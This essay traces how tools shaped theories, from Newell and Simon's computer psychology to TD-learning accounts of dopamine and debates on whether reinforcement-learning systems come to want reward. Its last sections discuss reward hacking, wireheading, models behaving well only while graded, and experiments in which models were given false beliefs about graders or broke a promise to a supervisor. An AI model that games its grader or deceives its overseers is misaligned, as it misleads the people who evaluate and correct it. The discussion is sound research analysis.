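As evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence, Newell and Simon pointed to programs that solved puzzles, played chess and interpreted visual scenes. To argue that such systems are necessary, they relied on programs that reproduced human behaviour and on the lack of any equally specific rival theory. That lack was a weak argument even then, and neural networks have since supplied a rival. AlphaZero, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein discuss, was given only the rules of chess and learned to win by playing millions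 of games against itself. Such a network stores what it has learned in its weights, without anything that looks like Newell and Simon's expressions. A defender could reply that the network still belongs to a symbol system because it runs on a digital computer, but then their hypothesis would explain very little about how networks or people think.

### Seriality and isolation

The computers of the time were serial, carrying out one operation after another. In 1979 Simon wrote that it had therefore been "natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". He was explaining the design of EPAM, a program that simulated how people memorise things, in which the amount learned was roughly proportional to the time spent. His remark is better evidence that the assumption was inherited from the computer than anything in the later correspondence, because he published it years before Gigerenzer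 put the thesis to him.

Newell and Simon also had an argument for seriality that did not depend on the hardware. If a system can do only a little processing in any short interval, they said, we might as well regard it as doing one thing at a time. This justifies treating people as serial for some purposes, but it doesn't show that they are, since a system could be slow even with many parts working at once. Newell himself complained in 1973 that psychologists kept framing questions as oppositions, such as serial versus parallel processing, and that the answers only became muddier.

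A later example comes from programmers' habits rather than from the machine. A subroutine is a set of instructions that the main program can call to do a specific job, such as finding a cube root. Introductory textbooks tell programmers to isolate subroutines, so that the main program can't access a subroutine's inner workings and the subroutine can't access the rest of the program. The computer runs equally well either way, but people find isolated subroutines easier to read, write and correct.

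The psychologist Willem Levelt built his 1989 model of speaking from "processing components" that correspond to subroutines and, like subroutines, are isolated from one another. Sotaro Kita and Stephen Levinson criticized the model for this isolation, which Gigerenzer calls its Achilles' heel. Isolating subroutines makes programs easier for people to write, but that is no reason to expect isolation in the mind. Levelt may have had another source, however, because he connected his components with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that some mental processes are closed to information from elsewhere in the mind. To settle whether the components are isolated, researchers have to test whether the processes involved in speaking affect one another.

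### Thinking aloud

The theory also changed what psychologists counted as data. In a 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon kept the words "experiment" and "subject" but applied them to a computer simulation and their program, the Logic Theorist. According to Gigerenzer and Sturm, the three first explained that they had built the program to prove theorems, not as a theory of human behaviour, but later in the paper offered it as an explanation of how people solve problems in logic.

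Simon liked to say that a running program is "the moment of truth". If the program solves the problem, its processes are enough to solve it, which many verbal theories of thinking could not show about theirs. But people might solve it differently. To find out, the team asked people to think aloud while they solved problems, then compared what they said with the program's steps. Psychologists had discredited introspection as a source of data fifty years earlier, so the team had to show that thinking aloud was different.

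Newell and Simon also drew new ideas for their theory from these records. In the summer of 1957, they studied the record of one person solving logic problems and extracted a method they called means–ends analysis. The solver compares the current situation with the goal, picks a difference, remembers an operation that usually reduces that kind of difference, applies it and compares again. Newell and Simon made this method the core of their next program, the General Problem Solver.

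Means–ends analysis was older than the computer. Simon (1992) traced it to the German psychologists Otto Selz, who explored it in 1913, and Karl Duncker, who had also asked people to think aloud. Simon insisted that his psychology extended earlier work rather than breaking with it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein accept the link to Duncker's method but reply that nobody in German or American psychology had described mental processes as computer processes before. Both points can be right, because Simon and Newell watched people solve problems, as others had done, and then described the method they found in a language of subroutines and symbol structures that came from programming. Their records of people solving problems are independent evidence for means–ends analysis, but much weaker evidence that the mind is organised like a program.

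### Fifty-six hours of debugging

If Gigerenzer's second claim is right, psychologists should have resisted the theory until they used computers themselves. His main example is Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies. Its co-founder George Miller was an early supporter of information-processing psychology, and the Center had its own computer, a PDP-4C. In an average week in 1965–66, the staff ran the machine for 83 hours but spent 56 of them on debugging and maintenance. One of the Center's technical reports was about "How to Be One-Up on a Computer Without Actually Ripping Out Its Wires". By 1969, researchers there had still not used the computer to simulate thinking.

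This shows that the tool was frustrating, but simulations are a poor measure of whether people accepted the theory. Miller had already published ideas so similar to Newell and Simon's, in a widely noticed 1960 book, that they accused him of stealing them. A historian who counts only simulations as acceptance will find less of it when computers are hard to use, whatever psychologists believe.

The other example is Simon's own university, now called Carnegie Mellon. From about 1961 he and his colleagues had money for computer simulation, and they tried to recruit the younger psychologists in the department. Most "felt pushed", Simon wrote, and stayed as close as they dared to behaviourism, which explained actions by their outward causes and avoided talk of mental processes. By 1973 the department had accepted simulation, and every paper its members gave at the university's yearly symposium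 on cognition mentioned some form of it.

Gigerenzer (2015), in *Computers*, says that most psychologists accepted the theory only after personal computers had entered their laboratories. Apple began selling personal computers in 1977 and IBM in 1981, but the change began earlier. Newell and Simon already described information processing as the leading view in cognitive psychology in 1975. They were not neutral, but the psychologists Palmer and Kimchi (1986) also wrote that it had dominated research for "the last decade or two", which puts the start between 1966 and 1976.

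Grant records fit the thesis better. Gigerenzer and Sturm report that only 15% of the cognitive research grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health included money for computing, such as hardware or programmers' salaries, in 1967, but 46% did by 1975. So psychologists were taking up computers and the theory together before Apple or IBM sold personal computers. Personal computers may then have helped the theory spread to less well-equipped departments.

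Gigerenzer's account fits philosophers less well. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam compared mind and brain to software and hardware, and the idea soon became influential in philosophy. Gigerenzer and Sturm use this to show that psychologists resisted an idea that was already available. But the idea's influence in philosophy also shows that a community could adopt the comparison without using computers in its research.

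### Simon's replies

Simon liked the thesis. In an email of September 1994, he called it "a valuable antidote to the ruling doctrine" that science begins with inspired theories. He also found the explanation of the slow acceptance convincing, since in 1979 he had himself blamed psychologists' unfamiliarity with computers. But he thought Gigerenzer and Goldstein's case was too one-sided. "Down with first causes!" he wrote. Earlier writers had looked for the first cause of discovery in theory, and he did not want anyone to repeat the mistake with tools.

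Simon agreed that the computer was the crucial new thing, but said that only people already asking how humans process information could have seen that use for it. Without the studies of organisations and of the early warning station, he thought he and Newell would have missed it, as the engineers and mathematicians did. Even John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, who independently thought of using computers to model symbolic processes, organised their programs around formal logic and missed heuristic search. Simon was recalling events from forty years before, and his account flatters him and Newell. But the early meeting at RAND supports it, and the example of McCarthy and Minsky shows that researchers could take different theories from the same tool.

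In a 1996 letter, Simon objected to the word "metaphor". He regarded his programs as psychological theories with the same standing as the differential equations of physics. The comparison is fair in that a program makes exact predictions that experimenters can check. But physicists who use an equation to describe a planet's orbit don't think the planet is solving it. Likewise, a program could predict what people do without showing that they think by running a program. That stronger claim is part of the physical symbol system hypothesis, and Simon needed separate evidence for it.

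Gigerenzer and Goldstein accepted the point about first causes. They now describe tools, data and theories as entangled in a process "that more closely resembles a spiral than a straight line". An interest in information processing led Newell and Simon to the computer, which supplied the concepts for a theory. The theory led them to use simulations and spoken records, which in turn suggested new programs.

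The spiral fits the history better than a single step from tool to theory, but it makes the thesis harder to refute. If influence can run in any direction, an interest that predates the tool no longer counts against the thesis. But critics can still check the more specific claims one at a time. Simon said in print that he took seriality from the computer, and Gigerenzer can point to the programming rule that Levelt's isolated components resemble. The spiral need not become the closed circle that Gigerenzer and Sturm fear, as long as people thinking aloud can behave in ways the program did not predict.

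### Familiarity or usefulness

Psychologists may have accepted the theory because computers had become familiar, or because computers had become good enough to test it. It is hard to tell which from the dates. The cost of computers fell about tenfold between 1970 and 1980, so more psychologists used them in the same years that simulation became practical. Simon's emails give more support to the second explanation. He wrote that personal computers with transportable disks had "made all the difference", and he thought the researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks owed much of their popularity to programs that others could take away and run. Running a program lets other researchers test the theory in it, as well as get used to it.

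The two explanations make different predictions about individual psychologists. If familiarity was enough, those who used computers only for statistics or to present stimuli should also have become more receptive to the theory. If usefulness mattered more, those who adopted it should have been mainly people who could run simulations or had seen simulations predict something new. Researchers at Harvard ran experiments on their computer for years without simulating thought. This is slight evidence against familiarity alone, but the computer was under repair most of the time, so they may never have become familiar with it.

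The psychologists who attended a summer school at RAND in 1958 would make a better test. The Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes* (1958) describes how they studied existing programs and learned to write their own in a language designed for symbols. Simon recalled that many of those who came to this and later workshops, 50 or 60 people in all, went home to computers badly suited to the work, so they knew the tool but could do little with it. If they still took up the theory sooner than colleagues who had not attended, that would favour familiarity as the explanation, provided they had not been keener on the theory to begin with.

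## A learning algorithm as a theory of dopamine

Newell and Simon could compare their programs only with what people said and did. In the 1990s, neuroscientists adopted an algorithm for training computers as a theory of part of the brain, and could compare it with the firing of single cells. These cells release dopamine, a chemical messenger that earlier research had linked to reward, learning and addiction. According to the theory, their firing signals a reward prediction error, which is how much better or worse things have just turned out than the animal expected.

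The algorithm, temporal-difference (TD) learning, is a form of reinforcement learning. Because developers also train AI systems with reinforcement learning, some alignment researchers look to the brain for evidence about the values such systems will acquire.

### From blocking to backgammon

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats with one cue until they fully expected what followed it, then presented a second cue alongside the first. The rats learned little about the second cue, even though the same outcome always followed it. This effect, known as blocking, shows that animals do not learn just because two things happen together. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) credits blocking with convincing psychologists that animals learn when their predictions fail.

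In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a formula. On each trial, the learner adds up the predictions from all the cues present and subtracts the total from the actual outcome. It then adjusts the strength of each cue in proportion to the difference. In Kamin's experiment the first cue already predicts the whole outcome, so the difference is zero and the second cue gains no strength.

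The Rescorla–Wagner formula treats a trial as a single moment, so it can't represent when a reward will come. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this limitation. Their TD algorithm divides time into states and estimates a value V for each one, which is the total reward to expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the learner calculates an error:

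δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state).

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of future rewards. The learner then changes V(state) by a fraction of δ.

TD learning came from applied mathematics as well as psychology. Applied mathematicians had been developing reinforcement learning from Richard Bellman's 1957 work on making decisions in sequence, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Programmers later used TD learning to train programs that played backgammon and chess at master level, so there were reasons beyond its fit to rats' behaviour to think it a good way to learn.

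### Light, then juice

Suppose a monkey sees a light and, a moment later, gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ = 1. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so we can set the value of waiting for it at 0. The value after the juice is also 0, because nothing more is coming.

| | δ when the light comes on | δ when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, V(light) = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
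| After learning, V(light) = 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, juice withheld | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

If the learner corrects its estimate by a tenth of the error δ on each trial, V(light) is 0.1 after the first trial, 0.19 after the second, and gradually approaches 1. As V(light) rises, the error at the juice shrinks toward zero and an error develops at the light.

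The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz had been recording from monkeys' dopamine neurons since the 1980s and had seen much the same pattern. *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) fitted the theory to his recordings. Read Montague told the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that journals had rejected the work seven times. Gigerenzer would expect this of reviewers who didn't know the algorithm, though journals reject papers for many reasons.

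*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) made the theory famous. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons in Schultz's experiments fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one. They did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when it failed to come. The match with the theory is not exact, because the dips in firing are smaller than the bursts. Defenders usually explain that neurons that fire slowly at rest have little room to slow down.

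### Making the neurons fire

The recordings could not show whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested this with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. A laser connected to a rat's brain by an optical fibre could then make its dopamine neurons fire.

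They first taught rats that a sound meant sugar water, then spent four days presenting the sound together with a flashing lamp. Normally the sound would block learning about the lamp. In one group, the laser made the dopamine neurons fire each time the sugar arrived, imitating a prediction error. A day later, they flashed the lamp alone. Rats in this group spent more time at the sugar port than rats whose neurons did not respond to the laser or rats that had received the stimulation between trials. The effect was clear only on the first of three test trials, and the average over all three narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055).

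A second set of experiments gave stronger results. Rats normally lost interest in the sound once the team stopped delivering sugar, but those stimulated when the sugar was due kept going to the port. The next day, without stimulation, they still did so more than the other rats, so the laser had not simply excited them for a moment.

The stimulation might have worked as an extra reward instead of an error. Steinberg and colleagues tested this by stimulating rats while they drank one of two flavours of sugar water, and found that the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, a 2019 review, describes a different result in monkeys, which learned within 20 to 25 repetitions to choose a picture followed by juice and stimulation over one followed by juice alone. TD learning can explain the monkeys' choice, because an artificial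 error should raise the value of the picture before it, but so can the idea that stimulation is pleasant.

In these experiments, researchers changed the supposed quantity in the brain and correctly predicted what the animal would do. Signal detection theory never had this kind of evidence for its little statistician. However, the experiments do not show that the error is about value. In model-free TD learning, the simplest form, a cue acquires only a number for how good it is, without any information about what will follow it.

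In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in three experiments, with and without rewards. The rats associated cues with whatever came next, even another worthless cue, but the cues themselves did not gain value. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue just after a reward. Rats no longer learned about the cue when the researchers silenced dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue.

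Dopamine also responds to stimuli that have never been linked to reward. *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* (Kutlu et al., 2022) found that new, neutral stimuli trigger dopamine release in mice and that the response fades as the mice get used to them. Raising or lowering this response changed how well the mice later learned about the same stimuli. Rescorla and Wagner's formula could not explain why familiarity with a cue slows later learning about it.

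### Looking back from the reward

These findings could lead to a broader theory in which dopamine signals errors about many things besides value. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed a more radical change in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They suggested that animals learn mainly by looking back from an important event to what came before it, rather than by learning what follows a cue. In their model, ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), dopamine marks an event as one whose causes are worth learning.

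Suppose a cue comes before every reward, but a reward follows only one cue in ten. The forward association, from cue to reward, is 10%, and the backward association, from reward to cue, is 100%. An animal that stores the backward association can still use Bayes's theorem to work out the forward one, multiplying the stored value by the number of rewards per cue (1 × 0.1 = 0.1).

The two theories make the same predictions for most standard experiments, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which their predictions differ. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core, the part of the brain where support for the prediction-error theory was strongest. In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. According to TD learning, the first drops should be the most surprising, so the dopamine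 response should begin high and fall slightly. Instead, the response rose in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't just slow to discover that they liked sugar.

In another test, two cues came in sequence before the reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine from the time of the second cue until the reward. Their simulation of TD learning predicted that the mice would not learn the task. All the mice learned it, and the first cue came to trigger dopamine release.

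All eleven tests favoured ANCCR. But Jeong and colleagues admit that they can't rule out every version of TD learning, because a theorist can choose which states an animal divides its experience into. With enough freedom, some choice may fit almost any result. For example, in 2013 researchers found that dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which the original theory does not allow. A theorist soon showed that TD learning produces such ramps if value rises more and more steeply near the goal. But Floeder, Jeong and colleagues then found ramps only when the gaps between trials were short compared with the trials themselves (*Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, 2025). The steepening alone does not explain this.

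Lechen Qian and colleagues at Harvard defended TD learning with an experiment. They gave mice extra rewards between trials, and both licking and the dopamine response to the usual cue declined. When a different cue announced the extra rewards, neither declined. This is a problem for ANCCR, because the usual cue came before a smaller share of the rewards in both cases. TD learning could explain the difference if it had suitable states for the time between trials. Qian's group also trained a neural network by TD learning and found that it developed such states by itself, which partly answers the complaint that theorists choose them to fit the data.

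### The dispute in 2026

The San Francisco group has since found a regularity that standard TD learning does not predict. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained two groups of 19 mice on the same tone and sugar water, with 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 for the other. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn, and the second needed 8.8. Both groups took about an hour and a half, so the first group's extra trials did not speed up its learning. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials in the second group. TD learning can fit these results if the learning rate is set ten times higher for the second group, but there would need to be a reason for choosing that number. In ANCCR, the tenfold difference follows from learning at each reward.

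Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, tested a stranger prediction. Mice learned that either of two tones, A and B, might bring sugar water. The researchers then played A without sugar until the mice stopped licking. Mice usually relearn quickly after this, which suggests they keep the old memory. But one group spent the following days hearing B with its usual rewards, and these mice were slow to relearn A, as though the rewards after B had erased the memory of A. ANCCR predicts this because each reward not preceded by A weakens the backward association.

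In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers mixed the two kinds of trial, and the TD-trained network did not reproduce that result in the group's simulations. Another prediction-error model, which assumes that animals infer a new hidden context when rewards stop, could explain the mixed version. But it wrongly predicted that memory would survive when the rewards after B came days later. When the researchers suppressed dopamine during the rewards in the mixed version, the mice kept their memory of A.

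These results are impressive, but much of the evidence for ANCCR comes from the laboratory that invented it. Dudhabhate and Costa think neuroscientists will either improve the TD theory substantially or abandon it. Costa is not neutral either, having led *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), which supports a third view, that dopamine signals errors in predicting neutral events as well as rewards. It now seems unlikely that dopamine carries only the δ of the 1997 theory, but every serious rival still includes errors of some kind, even ANCCR, which includes errors about how often events happen.

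### Whether the agreement is circular

Support for TD learning risks being circular in the way Gigerenzer and Sturm warn about, because TD learning began partly as a model of conditioning. Rescorla and Wagner designed their rule to explain results such as blocking, and Sutton and Barto extended it. Blocking in animals is therefore little new evidence for TD learning.

Schultz's recordings are much better evidence. Nobody had used dopamine neurons to design the algorithm, and he began recording from them years before anyone compared them with it. If the neurons had fired at every drop of juice, expected or not, the theory would have failed.

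But Schultz's choice of experiments drew on psychology. A profile by the Society for Neuroscience (2022) notes that he used concepts from animal learning theory to study single neurons. His monkeys did simple tasks with cues and rewards, the kind TD learning was meant to describe. Dudhabhate and Costa observe that dopamine mostly follows a simple TD model in tasks that the model can solve, and departs from it in others. Jeong and colleagues showed in simulations that ANCCR also reproduces many of the classic results. The original agreement is therefore good evidence that dopamine depends on what an animal has learned to expect, but weak evidence for TD learning over its rivals.

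TD learning also differs from the tools Gigerenzer studied because engineers first used it to train programs, not to evaluate theories. It became a research tool later, when neuroscientists began to calculate δ for each trial and search for brain activity that rose and fell with it. With this method, they can easily attribute a signal to TD learning even when another theory would describe it better.

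The psychologist Edward Tolman had shown long before that rats can learn their way around without any reward, and theories of dopamine that go beyond value revive this idea. Gigerenzer and Sturm cite a historian's argument that Tolman came to think of the rat's knowledge as a map because he studied rats in mazes. So critics of the dopamine theory, which came from a learning algorithm, may be using ideas that came from the maze. The dopamine theory avoided becoming circular because researchers could intervene in the brain and design tasks for which the theories made different predictions.

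### From dopamine to the values of AI

Shard theory is an account of how people and AI systems acquire values. Its proponents think that rewards gradually build up many separate desires, or "shards", each active in particular situations. Quintin Pope, one of its leading researchers, said on the podcast AXRP that the "workhorse" of human learning is basically loss minimisation and reward signals. He pointed to a "startling degree of convergence" between brains and the best AI systems. In his account, a brain learns mostly by predicting its sensory input, with some reinforcement learning on top, and a language model similarly learns to predict text and then gets a little reinforcement learning.

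Pope concludes that the best way to give an AI human values is to copy the process that forms them in people. He compares this to reproducing a painting. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a second painter may also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to ask for them. Similarly, developers who copy the human process might reproduce parts of human values that they don't know how to specify.

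The convergence between brains and AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because computer scientists took the prediction error from psychology and neuroscientists then took it back as a theory of dopamine. Citing the likeness as a discovery partly counts the same idea twice. Pope's general picture does not depend on TD learning and could survive if ANCCR turned out to be right. His argument for copying the process is more vulnerable, because it rests on nobody knowing which details matter. One of those details may be whether people learn forwards from cues or backwards from rewards, which neuroscientists have not settled.

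Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, uses a similar account of the brain to reach a gloomier conclusion. He divides the brain into a large part that learns during life, including the cortex, and a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that contains innate drives and supplies the rewards. Byrnes thinks developers may one day build AI that learns the way the cortex does. He thinks this AI would be ruthless unless they also worked out which innate drives make people care about one another and gave it something similar.

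Both researchers assume that genes specify little of what the cortex will learn, and that most human values must therefore come from learning guided by reward. Byrnes applies the comparison mainly to future systems built like brains, while Pope also applies it to current language models. Pope's version therefore also assumes that the differences in training don't matter much. For example, a person's reward system operates from birth, whereas developers usually add reinforcement learning after a language model has learned to predict text.

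Even a correct theory of dopamine would leave much of the argument unsettled. TD learning can produce a backgammon player or a chess player, depending on the game and the rewards, so two systems with the same learning rule need not end up with similar values. The rule also doesn't determine whether a system will want the reward itself or the things that happened to bring it.

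## Reward in reinforcement learning as a theory of what AI systems want

Because reinforcement learning adjusts an AI system so that it earns more reward, many writers on AI safety have inferred that a capable system trained this way will want reward. A system that wants reward might behave well only while someone is grading it. It might also try to take over the process that assigns the reward, which alignment researchers call wireheading.

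A system that earns a lot of reward may want something that usually came with reward during training, rather than reward itself, or it may have many habits and no single aim. Either kind of system would act just like one that wants reward as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developers intended.

### A definition and an ideal agent

In the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". This could describe either the learning procedure, which changes the policy to raise the reward, or the policy itself, which chooses the actions. The two are easy to confuse because researchers call the learner an "agent" and usually draw reward as something the environment gives it.

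Some early theoretical work on advanced AI made no distinction between the reward an agent receives and what it wants. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an idealised agent, as always picking the action with the highest expected reward. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the final goal of reinforcement learning agents in general to be maximising future reward, and thought wireheading likely once they understood the world well enough.

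In a neural network, such a goal could only come from training.

### One step of a policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use on language models, adjust the policy's parameters directly. In the simplest version, the policy takes an action a, receives a reward R, and the training procedure changes the parameters θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a).

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(a) is the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The learning rate α is a small number that sets the size of the step.

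Suppose a policy has two actions, left and right, and keeps one score for each. It turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

π(left) = 1 / (1 + e^−(left score − right score)).

Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The policy goes left and gets a reward of 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the left score and −0.5 for the right score. With a learning rate of 0.1, the left score rises to 0.05 and the right score falls to −0.05. The difference between them is now 0.1, so the probability of going left is 1 / (1 + e^−0.1), or about 52.5%.

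A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 55%, a reward of 0 would have left it at 50%, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 47.5%. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the reward, because reward enters the formula only as a multiplier. The policy never receives the reward as an input, and the formula doesn't require the policy to represent reward. Over many steps, though, these changes tend to produce policies that get more reward.

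### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) concluded that researchers should not expect reward to become a trained system's main goal. He had believed the opposite, even while writing a PhD on reinforcement learning theory. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

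His main example is a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While it does this, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish and bins, and the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot works out that a person triggers the reward by pressing a button. The robot has never acted for the sake of the button, so this discovery gives it no reason to press the button. It may even have a reason not to, since pressing the button would train it to care about buttons and leave the rubbish where it is.

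One objection is that training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If a system gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects all score equally well. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, but few of them make that their main purpose.

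Certain algorithms provably end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself, and that people can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never taking it, however rewarding it would be.

Sam Ringer, another alignment researcher, made a similar argument by describing what happens to the policy during training. The policy acts, the episode ends, and the training procedure changes its weights. It acts slightly differently in the next episode, but it is never given anything. Ringer compares developers' use of reward to a breeder choosing which dogs to breed, rather than to someone motivating a dog with a biscuit.

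This is accurate for the simplest policy gradients but less so for other methods. Many systems include a second network, called a critic, which learns to predict reward and may share weights with the policy. When a system that plans ahead, such as AlphaZero, simulates a game to the end, it can score that game by its actual result, so the more it searches, the closer it comes to choosing whatever maximises reward. The contrast with the biscuit is also weaker than it seems, because a dog's brain doesn't receive the biscuit either, only signals that change its connections.

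Turner and Ringer were right that we can't infer what a system wants from the textbook objective of reinforcement learning. But they too were reasoning from the tool, using its update rule instead, and we can't infer what a system wants from that either. The update rule strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action, which could include a thought about reward.

### Selection for scoring well

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied this way in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands its situation well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to get more reward than trying to do the task, so gradient descent should favour this strategy over time. Turner's example of the red object assumes that reward and the task never diverge, but in practice they nearly always do, at least slightly. Lukas Finnveden gave the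 case of an AI trained on human ratings, which can almost always do a little better by working out what the rater would score highest.

Steven Byrnes, whose views on the brain resemble Turner's, thought that whether a system tries to maximise reward could depend on what it learns first. Early in training, reward may track the task closely enough that the system comes to care about the task. By the time it understands how its training works, it may avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. But Byrnes preferred the weaker claim that a system won't necessarily try to maximise reward, and thought some of Turner's statements were too general because reinforcement learning algorithms vary so much.

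The disagreement was partly about whether a system would ever start to think about reward. Wei Dai imagined a curious system that notices that a number in its input rises and falls with its behaviour, and considers trying to raise that number. If the system tried, the training procedure would strengthen the attempt. Quintin Pope objected that a policy gradient can't strengthen something the system never does.

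Wei Dai's story is much easier to imagine for language models. Turner was mostly thinking of robots that learn from scratch, and he said in the essay that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning. It can reason about what its grader will reward in the first step of training, and the update will strengthen that reasoning if it earns more reward. Turner has since said that he overlooked this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to become a system's main motive by default.

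### Random rewards

If rewards are unrelated to what a policy does, the update above should teach it nothing on average. In the two-action example, left and right would be rewarded equally often, and the changes would cancel out. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

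Their explanation involves a detail of GRPO, the policy-gradient method used for training. To keep training stable, GRPO stops pushing up the probability of a piece of text once it has risen by a set fraction. If the fraction is 20%, text with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but text with a probability of 90% never does, because its limit would be 108%. As a result, random rewards can strengthen what the model already does often. Before training, this model reasoned by writing computer code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code. Training with spurious rewards raised that share to over 90%.

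Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, which did not have the same useful habits to amplify. The Qwen model can't have learned to pursue correct answers from rewards that didn't depend on its answers, but a developer who looked only at its score might easily have thought it had. The result from Shao and colleagues therefore supports Turner's view that reward reshapes a network without giving it a goal. It is much weaker evidence about the motives of systems trained with informative rewards, because those systems can gain by working out what the grader rewards.

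### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. As models began to do this more often, some readers took this as proof that Turner was wrong.

Turner disagrees. He thinks a model that hard-codes the answers has found an unintended way to meet the specification, but has not tried to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He points to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gave a model a series of tasks that led towards editing its own reward function, and the model almost never edited it. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may just mean doing well, may be repeating text about AI from its training data, or may want the reward as a means to something else.

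*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes learning a narrow trick from seeking reward. A model can learn to mark difficult tests to be skipped without considering what its grader rewards, while a reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns the reward.

But they use "reward-seeking" more broadly than Turner uses "reward optimiser". For them, a model seeks reward to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It may do so to win approval or to protect some other goal, and it need not tamper with anything. The grader can also be a test or a monitor that isn't used in training. Evidence of reward-seeking in this sense therefore might not contradict Turner's prediction.

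### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, wrote *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The paper describes a way to distinguish a model that follows its grader from one that follows its developers. These models act alike when the grader and developers agree, so the researchers gave models false beliefs that the grader and developers wanted different things.

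They had a language model write thousands of fake documents, including news articles, training manuals and transcripts of meetings. One set might claim that OpenAI's automatic graders reward double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership insists on single ones. The researchers trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies coding tasks that did not mention the preferences. The measure is

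gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them.

A positive gap means that the model's answers favour what the grader prefers. The documents describe what each party prefers but not how an AI behaves, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers used two parties with conflicting preferences because documents about only one party had misled them in trial runs. For example, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that EU law favours a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership would want to comply. If the documents covered only one party, a model that wants to help its users could likewise seem to be seeking reward.

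Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. Across three coding style choices and 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly than earlier ones when it conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. When two of those other three conflicted with each other, how strongly the model favored one over the other changed much less between checkpoints.

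The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In the main test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which it made the promise and broke it.

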